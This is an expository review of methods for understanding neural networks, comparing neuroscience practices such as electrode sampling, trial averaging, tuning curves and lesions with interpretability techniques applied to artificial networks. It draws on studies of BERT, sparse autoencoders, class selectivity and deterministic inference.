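Lindsay's example is a network trained to recognize handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. The researcher applies demixed principal component analysis, which tries to split the network's activity into components that each follow one factor, here the digit or the kind of noise. The method gets the lowest grade if the components stay mixed. If they separate, the researcher removes those that follow the noise and runs the rest of the network. The method gets the top grade if recognition then improves as predicted.

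Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay counts this as an advantage over a chip, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures. Some methods are unsuitable for this kind of test. For example, ordinary networks have no random variation between trials, so the results of a study of how neurons share such variation would depend on how the experimenter added it.

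The scale measures whether a method leads to correct predictions, which it can do without giving much understanding. On the chip, the link from the registers to the accumulator could earn the top grade because an intervention would confirm it, but Jonas and Kording would still say it explains very little.

### Tests on networks so far

Researchers have tested individual methods this way, but nobody appears to have published the full comparison of many methods across many networks. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Northeastern University's notice of a later journal paper, still calls such a test "much-needed". Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, cite the chip experiment and a 2022 lesion study as tests of methods on systems that researchers can observe completely.

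That lesion study comes closest to what Lindsay had in mind. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. When they removed one neuron at a time, neuron 0 seemed unimportant. But when they cut one connection at a time, cutting neuron 0's inhibitory connection to itself did the most damage.

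Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the contradiction to the neuron's role of selecting "no action". Without the inhibition, the neuron became overactive and the player froze. Removing the whole neuron did no harm because doing so also removed the cause of the freezing. To account for such interactions, they calculated each neuron's Shapley value, its average effect on the score when added to many different combinations of the other neurons. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important.

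Recorded activity can be just as misleading. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Lindsay's team found that some highly selective units in an image network had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found a unit that contributed strongly to the output even though its activity hardly varied. Their network has less bearing on the argument about layers, because training had changed only its output connections.

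*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairer test, on a network whose layers had all been trained together. The network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one easy and one hard, and answered both perfectly on new examples. In the last layer before the answers, the easy question accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in activity and the hard one for only about 5 percent. The leading principal components clearly separated the inputs by their answer to the easy question but not the hard one. A researcher who relied on these components could miss half of what the network does.

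Neither this network nor the Space Invaders player was engineered in independent layers, so the chip's design cannot be the whole reason the methods failed on it. The layered design did make the chip an unusually hard case for lesions, but a method is not reliable just because the system it is used on was trained gradually.

Methods for comparing whole models have also had mixed results. Neuroscientists often judge a network as a model of the brain by how well its activity predicts that of recorded neurons. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a known network and included a separately trained network of the same design among the candidate models. The usual regression method ranked the right design first for most layers but a wrong one first for several. In one case it ranked a network with feedback connections above the right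 design, although the target had no such connections. A second method, which compares patterns of similarity much like representational similarity analysis, ranked the right design first for every target tested, though sometimes narrowly.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested whether complete recordings are enough to recover a mechanism. They simulated a zebrafish larva whose visual and swimming circuit has 36 recorded units, then had a language model search for programs that predicted the circuit's activity. The best program beat standard forecasting methods on familiar kinds of visual motion, but it failed on a new kind and got the connections wrong. When the researchers supplied a list of which connections existed, without their strengths, the model found a program that predicted activity well for the new motion and closely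 matched the connections' true signs and strengths.

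## Recording a few neurons and averaging repeated trials

Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of the neurons in an area, and they present each stimulus many times and average the responses. They do both because they have limited access to the brain, but AI researchers still use versions of both methods.

### Why electrodes favour busy neurons

An electrode can detect spikes from neurons up to about 50 micrometres away. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, about a hundred neurons should lie within that distance, but researchers generally report fewer than ten from a single recording channel. The electrode may damage some cells on its way in, and the body of the probe may block signals from others. Many of the missing neurons probably fire so rarely that nobody notices them.

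Sorting software makes the problem worse. As *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* points out, the software needs tens of spikes from a neuron to recognize that they come from one cell, so a neuron that fires five times in a session is missing from the results. Experimenters also add bias. According to *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, the most common procedure was long to push a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex in search of vigorous spiking. Many experimenters also presented a "search stimulus" and kept the cells that responded to it. *More than expected*, a study of the relay between the eye and the cortex in monkeys, adds that people who searched this way may have overlooked neurons whose spikes have an unusual shape.

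To find out what such searches miss, neuroscientists need a method that picks cells regardless of their activity. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, pressed a glass pipette against one neuron at a time in awake rats. This method depends on touching the cell, so it works as well on silent neurons as on active ones. Half of the neurons they tested did not change their firing in response to any sound. Fewer than 5 percent responded strongly (above 20 spikes a second) at any instant, and about 16 percent produced half of all the spikes. Quiet cells are even more common in part of the hippocampus, where *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 recordings came from silent neurons.

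This bias can change the description of a whole brain area. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues compared 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes and 41,578 recorded with calcium imaging in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (2021). All came from the visual cortex of awake mice that saw the same moving gratings, still gratings, photographs and film clips. In the electrode data, the largest group of neurons, about 40 percent, responded reliably to all four kinds of stimulus, and every group responded to at least one. In the imaging data, only about 10 percent responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none. Someone who had only the electrode data might conclude that ordinary pictures drive most of the mouse's visual cortex, but the imaging data alone might leave them unsure what most of it does.

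To make the two sets of results match, Siegle's team had to discard between 61 and 93 percent of the least active imaged neurons, or accept only the cleanest electrode recordings. Using cleaner recordings helps because stray spikes from a responsive neighbour can make a quiet neuron look responsive. The two methods did agree on which stimuli neurons preferred, so the bias mainly affected estimates of how many neurons respond. Imaging also exaggerates bursts of spikes and often misses single ones, and Siegle's team did not treat its results as the correct answer.

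### Units chosen for their strongest examples

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, including those that are rarely active. But they can't inspect thousands of units by eye, so they often make a similar selection after recording. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers found the 50 image patches that most activated each feature of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by their average activation on those patches, kept the top 100, and picked eight that were easy to interpret, such as landing gear and cockpits. They then ran ablations on the same 50 patches per feature. Such an experiment can show what a clear feature does on the patches that activate it most, but it provides little evidence about the other features, or about the same feature when it is only weakly active.

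Judging a unit by its strongest examples can also produce a false interpretation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They looked at which sentences most activated individual "neurons", their term for positions in the model's final vector. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, its strongest examples began with a date and described a historical event. On sentences from novels, the strongest examples described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

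Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random picks. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both judges also saw a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which are weighted combinations of positions that nobody had reason to think meaningful. A clear theme among the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that theme.

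Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, and the farthest sentences in one region may have nothing in common with those in another. The study covered only 25 neurons, all of them positions in a vector rather than units inside a feed-forward layer. Its advice to test an interpretation on several collections applies to both kinds of neuron.

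Later researchers have partly followed this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) looked at units that promote one particular next word and checked that each unit's top examples came from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit responded most strongly only in certain contexts. Mixing sources also doesn't reveal what a unit does at lower activations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, but a label based on them would have been too narrow because its weaker examples seemed to concern international conflict in general.

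Having a language model describe each feature has not removed the problem. Researchers usually have a second model score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated this procedure on about 250 features at a time, changing one step each time. When they changed only which examples were randomly drawn from the same text, the old and new lists of the ten best-scoring features overlapped no more than chance would predict (0.4 features on average) under three of the four scoring methods. The mean score for all features stayed fairly steady under most of the changes, so a researcher who reported only the mean would miss the change in which features scored best.

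Some changes in the ranking are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings from two collections of general web text. Ranking features by their effect on the model has a different weakness. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features with the largest ablation effects often depend on the autoencoder's random seed, because these features reproduce one dominant component of the activations.

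### The cost of recording everything

Researchers could avoid choosing units in advance by saving every activation, but the files would be enormous. Take a language model that has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, and store each number in 2 bytes. One vector per layer for a single token takes

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or 1.31 megabytes. A billion tokens would take about 1.3 petabytes, enough to fill 1,300 one-terabyte drives. This leaves out the units inside the feed-forward layers, which usually outnumber the positions in the vector.

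Exact replay makes most of this storage unnecessary. By a common rule of thumb, a transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights. For this model that is 64 billion weights, or 129 gigabytes, and the billion tokens of text take about 4 gigabytes more. A researcher can store just the weights and the text, in about a ten-thousandth of the space, and regenerate any activation from them. This takes computing time, so researchers usually calculate what they need during the run and discard the rest, knowing they can run the model again if a new question comes up. For every unit they might keep a running average, a histogram and a few random examples from each part of its range.

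Researchers who can read every unit in a model still have to choose which inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. Any general claim about what a unit responds to is therefore based on a sample of inputs, and the BERT study shows how misleading a narrow sample can be.

Recording only a few units fails the full-access test, and AI researchers should drop it. They should show random examples from a unit's whole range of activation, drawn from several collections of text, instead of listing only the examples that activate it most strongly. They should also show random directions for comparison. When they present a few striking units as illustrations, they should say how many they examined before choosing those. Sampling inputs passes the test, because even full access to a network would not let anyone run every possible text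 through it.

### Why neuroscientists average trials

If a neuron's response to one stimulus varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent trials has a standard error of

σ/√n

If a neuron's firing rate varies across trials with a standard deviation of 5 spikes a second, averaging 25 trials gives a standard error of 1 spike a second, and averaging 100 gives 0.5. Experimenters often run out of time before they have recorded enough trials. Hromádka's team pooled tones of similar frequency to get more trials for each comparison, and left natural sounds out of one analysis because the sounds had not been repeated often enough.

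The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that slow changes in an animal's alertness give every pair of trials a correlation of 0.1. The standard error becomes

σ√((1 + 0.1(n − 1))/n)

which, for the same spread of 5, never falls below about 1.6 however many trials the experimenter runs.

A neural network with no random element has a σ of zero for a fixed input, so one run gives the exact value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that when a researcher alters the network, the activations and output are still fixed as long as the input and the intervention are. Chatbots' answers often vary because the system picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. That choice comes after the forward pass and does not affect the activations for the text so far.

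### When identical runs differ

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the system always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines gave a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

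The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines found that a forward pass is rarely affected by a graphics processor adding the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation for the differences. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

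A server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size, and its software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting three operations (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. On a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, and a better attention routine reduced it to 42. Results can still differ between processor types or software versions.

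A researcher with full access can make runs exactly repeatable by fixing the batch size, hardware and software, or by using slower deterministic operations. When comparing a normal run with an altered one, the researcher can also run the unaltered model under both sets of conditions to measure how much difference rounding makes. These are better remedies than averaging, so AI researchers should stop repeating an identical input to average out noise.

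### Variation that replay does not remove

Averaging over different prompts instead estimates a unit's average activation over all prompts of a given kind. A researcher may know the activation on each of 25 prompts exactly and still be unsure of this average. The standard error is again σ/√n, but σ is now the standard deviation between prompts. The average may also hide important differences between prompts. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has an average of 5, even though its activation is not 5 on any prompt.

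Training also adds variation, as with the autoencoder features that change from one training run to the next. Testing more prompts doesn't measure this variation, just as recording more neurons from one mouse doesn't measure how much mice differ. Researchers therefore need other training runs to support a claim about a type of model, but not a claim about one particular model.

Testing many hypotheses also produces false findings. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 768 positions each, or 9,216 positions. If a researcher tests every position for a correlation with some property of the text, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, about 460 positions will pass even if none is related to the property. Exact activations don't prevent this, because the coincidences come from the sample of texts. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction,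 divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000005. Less strict methods limit the share of false findings among the results that pass, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one of these to autoencoder features.

In a famous demonstration of the problem, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Without a correction for the thousands of small cubes of the image tested, the standard analysis found activity related to the task. *Go Figure* (2025) objects that people often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when its only message was to correct for multiple comparisons. Because the original data had been lost, *Go Figure* reports a scan of another dead salmon, and the results before and after correction matched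 the original ones.

### Tests against randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's success, because even random layers pass on some information about the words in the review.

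The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomized copies of itself. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and counts the copies, k, that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which is the probability of so good a score if training had made no difference, is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

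Using 100 copies changed the interpretation of several familiar results. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the tone of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still carry this information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words. A third test, on a small model called Pythia, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so some of their accuracy came from training.

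Statistical tests are therefore worth keeping in AI interpretability. Full access makes them stronger, because researchers can compare a network with randomized copies of it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The copies need no training, so the tests take little compute. But they can't settle every dispute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and that more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

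### How certain an intervention result is

Researchers who alter a network often report only an average effect over a few thousand prompts. They may also watch the average as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary margin of error too narrow. Asiaee adapts statistical methods that allow for this. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard margin at 95 percent confidence is

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

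With 2,000 prompts, this gives a margin of 0.030, provided the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. A simple version that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results has a margin of 0.070. A more elaborate version narrows faster when the scores vary little, and its margin was about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiment.

That experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Asiaee gave it altered prompts that disrupted this behaviour, then replaced the activations of 13 attention heads (parallel parts of its attention layers) with their values from the original prompts. This recovered 97 percent of the behaviour on average. The simple method needed 1,875 samples to establish that the true figure was at least 90 percent, and the elaborate one needed 102. When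 a researcher compares many sets of heads and reports the best, Asiaee recommends a stricter threshold for each set.

The result also depends on which interventions the researcher averages over. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then, in both versions, replaced some internal values with those from other images. The two versions gave the same answer 98 percent of the time when each value had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, but only 56 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee's method can give a reliable margin of error for either figure, but the researcher still has to decide which kind of intervention is relevant to the claim.

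## Tuning curves and the selectivity of single units

A neuroscientist averages a neuron's response over repeated trials to get one number for each stimulus, then plots these numbers for a series of related stimuli to get a tuning curve. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) calls the tuning curve the standard tool for describing sensory neurons, from cells in the visual cortex to the cells crickets use to detect wind. AI researchers plot the same curves for units in neural networks, and many have also adopted the idea behind them, that the preferences of single units explain what a network does.

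### From Hubel and Wiesel to a fitted curve

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation tuning by accident. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they showed a cat light and dark spots while listening to its visual cortex over a loudspeaker, but the neurons stayed silent. One day in 1958, after several hours with the same cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's moving edge, not to the dot.

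Hubel and Wiesel then tested single cells with light and dark bars. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* explains that they compared a cell's responses to bars at various angles. Most neurons in the first visual area of the cortex preferred one orientation and responded only within one region of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. *Biologically-Based Computation* presents the experiment as a tuning curve, which plots average firing rate against the angle of the bar.

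Experimenters have time to test only some angles, so they usually fit a smooth function to the averages. A common choice for a bell-shaped curve is

f(θ) = b + A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)²/(2w²))

Here θ is the angle of the bar, θ₀ the neuron's preferred angle, b its firing rate for angles far from θ₀, A the height of the peak above b, and w the width of the curve. A computer finds the four values that bring the curve closest to the measured averages. Suppose the fitted values are θ₀ = 40°, b = 2, A = 20 and w = 20°. The neuron then fires 22 times a second for a bar at 40°, about 14 times at 60° and about twice at 100°.

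An experimenter recording from a single cell with an electrode could change the picture shown to the animal but could not see what the other cells were doing, so the relationship between the picture and that cell was almost the only thing available to explain. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Morcos and Macke attribute neuroscientists' focus on clearly tuned neurons partly to these limits on recording. They add that later studies found that such neurons are relatively uncommon. Neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a good deal of the information an animal needs for a task, especially when researchers analyze many of them together.

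A clearly tuned neuron may be more informative about stimuli on either side of its peak than about the peak itself. In the example above, turning the bar from 40° to 45° changes the firing rate by only 0.6 spikes a second, but turning it from 60° to 65° changes the rate by 3. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a neuron's response reduces uncertainty about each stimulus. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the neuron gave the most information about angles 37° to either side of its peak, close to where the curve was steepest. With four times as much noise, it gave the most information about the peak, because noise hides small differences in firing rate but a very high rate is still easy to detect.

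AI researchers usually label a unit by whatever activates it most, which uses only the peak of its tuning curve. Random noise would help to justify this, but exact replay removes it, so a unit's moderate activations may be just as informative. Some variability remains, however, because a unit tuned to angle may also respond to contrast or background. Butts and Goldman count the effects of any stimulus property that the curve leaves out as noise too.

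### The class selectivity index

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes that have no natural order, so the tuning curve of one of its units is a bar chart with the mean activation for each class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reduced this chart to a single number, using an index modelled on those in neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest)/(μmax + μrest)

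Here μmax is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μrest is its mean activation for all the other classes. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the selectivity is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

The index omits much of the information in the bar chart. Means of 0.009 and 0.001 also give an index of 0.8, although such a unit is hardly ever active. In a network with five classes of animal and five of vehicle, a unit whose activation is 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle separates the two groups perfectly, but μrest is 4/9, or 0.44, and the index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index undervalues units with some information about many classes. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which scores such units higher, and got similar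 results.

### The dispute over selective units

By 2018, AI researchers had published many examples of selective units, including one in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a review was positive. According to Morcos and colleagues, nobody had tested whether the selective units were the ones a network needed.

They tested this on three networks. One recognized handwritten digits, another sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the third, which was much larger, sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. They then ranked the units by selectivity and by the drop in performance, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

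The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for the small photographs, so in the photograph network the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues warned that researchers may be misled if they explain a network through its highly selective units, or through the images that excite those units most. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether the result applied to simpler features.

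Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so the loss on youth hostels lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. When the researchers removed units in the same layer one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

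Some of this damage could be chance, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if little has changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. Removing them did less damage to individual classes than removing real units did, so the units in this network do have a special role. When they removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, whereas removing units at random had almost no effect.

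Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict the damage to the most affected class. The relationship is fairly weak. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, reported a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 and noted that many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. The most affected class is also not always the one to which the unit responds most strongly.

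### Retraining networks to be less selective

The experiments so far had all removed units from trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out two problems with this. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little harm even when the information is essential. And damage from removing a selective unit doesn't show that the network had to learn one, since the network may have come to rely on the unit only because it was there throughout training.

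Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead. To the loss, the quantity that training reduces, they added a second term:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

With a negative α, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it. With a positive α, training increases it. For each value of α they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. These are the results of reducing selectivity in two designs:

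| Network and pictures | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200 classes | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, ten classes | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, ten classes | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2 points |

Training for more selectivity made both networks less accurate. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α, and it fell to about 25 percent at the largest.

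A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading each preference over many units, so that no single unit looks selective but a direction still does. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions. These were more selective than the individual units, as expected from a search for the best case, but they too became less selective as the penalty grew. The networks had therefore lost selectivity overall, rather than just moving it from units to directions.

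Neuroscientists can't do this experiment on a brain, because an animal can't relearn to see with a penalty on each neuron's selectivity. Researchers can test whether a network needs a property at all by retraining it, while recordings and lesions can only show how a brain uses the properties it already has.

The answer applies to networks in general, so a particular network trained without the penalty may still depend on its selective units, as the place network depended on its bed unit to recognize youth hostels. The experiment also covered only class selectivity in image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos cite studies suggesting that networks do rely on other kinds of selectivity. Ukita (2018) found that removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing weakly tuned ones, and Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found the same for units selective for linguistic features.

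### Directions and groups of units

In a second paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos proposed a way to find out whether a network relies on selective units or on preferences spread across many of them. The researcher first removes the units that are selective for some feature, such as curves. The researcher then removes the direction that represents curves across the whole layer, and compares the damage. If x is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the activations without that direction are

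x′ = x − (x · d)d

where x · d, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far x extends along d. Suppose ten units each have an activation of 1 when a curve is present, and d gives them equal weight. Setting one unit to zero removes a tenth of the signal, and the other nine may be enough for the rest of the network. Subtracting the direction removes all of it.

Oskin made this comparison in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), using a language model with 125 million weights. A quarter of each feed-forward layer consisted of units designed to compute logical combinations such as "A and not B", in the hope that people could interpret them. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing its output barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the direction for the same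 distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. For a unit that marked sentence boundaries, removing the matching direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

Removing a random direction may do very little damage, so these ratios don't mean the model stopped working. They do show that a unit can reliably indicate something the model uses even though the model can manage without that unit. Oskin concludes that researchers who remove only single units from a network with this much duplication will underestimate the importance of what the units represent. This evidence comes from a small model with an unusual design, in which fewer than ten of the logical units were clearly readable.

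In another experiment, removing selective units in groups had strong effects. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues describe Topo-Omni, a model that processes pictures, sound and text. They gave each unit a place on an imaginary sheet and trained the model further so that neighbouring units would respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex often do. They then compared the units' responses to faces and to objects, a standard test from brain imaging, and found a cluster of face-selective units.

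When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the units in the model's vision component, its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it could still recognize bodies, scenes and objects nearly as well as before. Suppressing the units selective for those categories left face recognition almost intact. The researchers also pushed face-selective units towards the activity that faces produce. When they did this to 15 percent of those units, the model reported a face in nearly every picture, whatever the picture showed. The same treatment had a much weaker effect for the other categories.

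In this model, selectivity did identify units that control perception, although the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does alone. Suppressing a whole group avoids the problem that other units can make up for the loss of a single one. Arranging the units on a sheet may not be essential, since AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers have done similar experiments on ordinary models. The sheet mainly gathers the face-selective units into one compact region, which makes the experiment easier to compare with electrical stimulation of the brain.

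### Choosing what to vary

A tuning curve shows how a unit responds to the property the researcher chose to vary, which may not be the property that matters. On the simulated computer chip, some transistors were tuned to the brightness of a pixel they had nothing to do with. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) gives an example from image networks in which a router sends each picture to two of several subnetworks, called experts. One expert seemed to be selective for deer when tested on pictures from ten classes. When the researchers tested it on THINGS, a collection of about 26,000 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, they found that it responded most strongly to a grainy texture that the deer pictures happened to share.

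Full access let Tangtartharakul and Storrs bypass the router and send every picture through every expert. If they had looked only at the pictures each expert normally receives, they would have confused the router's selectivity with the expert's own. They also tried to explain the responses with 66 properties that people use when judging how similar objects are, such as being metallic or related to animals. In a network with four experts, these properties accounted for 42 to 54 percent of the variation in the router's scores, but only 13 to 20 percent of the variation in the strength of the experts' responses. The list therefore omits most of what drives the experts.

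### Gradients and optimized inputs

Barrett and colleagues list gradients among the things AI researchers can use and neuroscientists usually can't. A gradient measures how much a unit's activation would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and an experimenter who could only present pictures would have to alter each one in turn to measure its effect. In a network, one backward calculation from the unit to the input gives all the effects at once, so the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which property to vary.

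However, the gradient applies only to small changes around one picture, and people can read too much into it. Leavitt and Morcos discuss methods that use gradients to highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a network's answer. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, many of these methods produced almost the same highlights. The highlights tended to follow edges in the picture, which look important to people whatever the network is doing.

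By following the gradient repeatedly, a researcher can also create an input that excites a unit strongly:

new x = x + η × (gradient of the activation at x)

Here x is the current picture and η is a small number that sets the step size. This method is feature visualization, which Olah counted among the advantages of studying artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues treat it as a modern way of finding a neuron's preferred stimulus. In the image network VGG-M, it produced edges for the early layers, complicated textures for the middle ones and object-like pictures for the last, though many of the textures had no obvious meaning.

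An optimized input can be unlike anything the unit normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Huszár (2017) of a unit that detects random static, in which every pixel varies independently around mid-grey. Plain grey is the single most probable picture, because every pixel has its most likely value, but real static is never plain grey. If each of the 150,528 pixel values has a standard deviation of 1, a typical picture of static lies at a distance of about 388 (the square root of 150,528) from plain grey. The optimization may still produce a grey square, and anyone who saw only that square would misunderstand the unit.

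Leavitt and Morcos also caution against assuming that such a picture shows how the unit behaves in general, or that the unit has a clear function in the network. An optimized input is therefore best used to suggest a hypothesis. If it suggests that a unit detects dogs' ears, the researcher can measure the unit's activation on many photographs with and without ears, then remove the unit to see which of the network's answers change.

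### Checking a tuning curve against the weights

With full access, a researcher can also check whether the weights leading into a unit would produce its tuning. Suppose an earlier layer has four units that prefer lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each has an activation of 1 for its preferred angle, 0.3 for angles 45° away and 0 for the angle 90° away. A later unit has a weight of 1 from the 45° unit, −1 from the 135° unit and 0 from the others. A line at 45° gives it a total of 1. A line at 0° or 90° gives 0.3 − 0.3, or 0, and a line at 135° gives −1, which the unit's activation function turns into 0. The researcher can therefore predict a peak at 45° from the weights before showing the network any lines.

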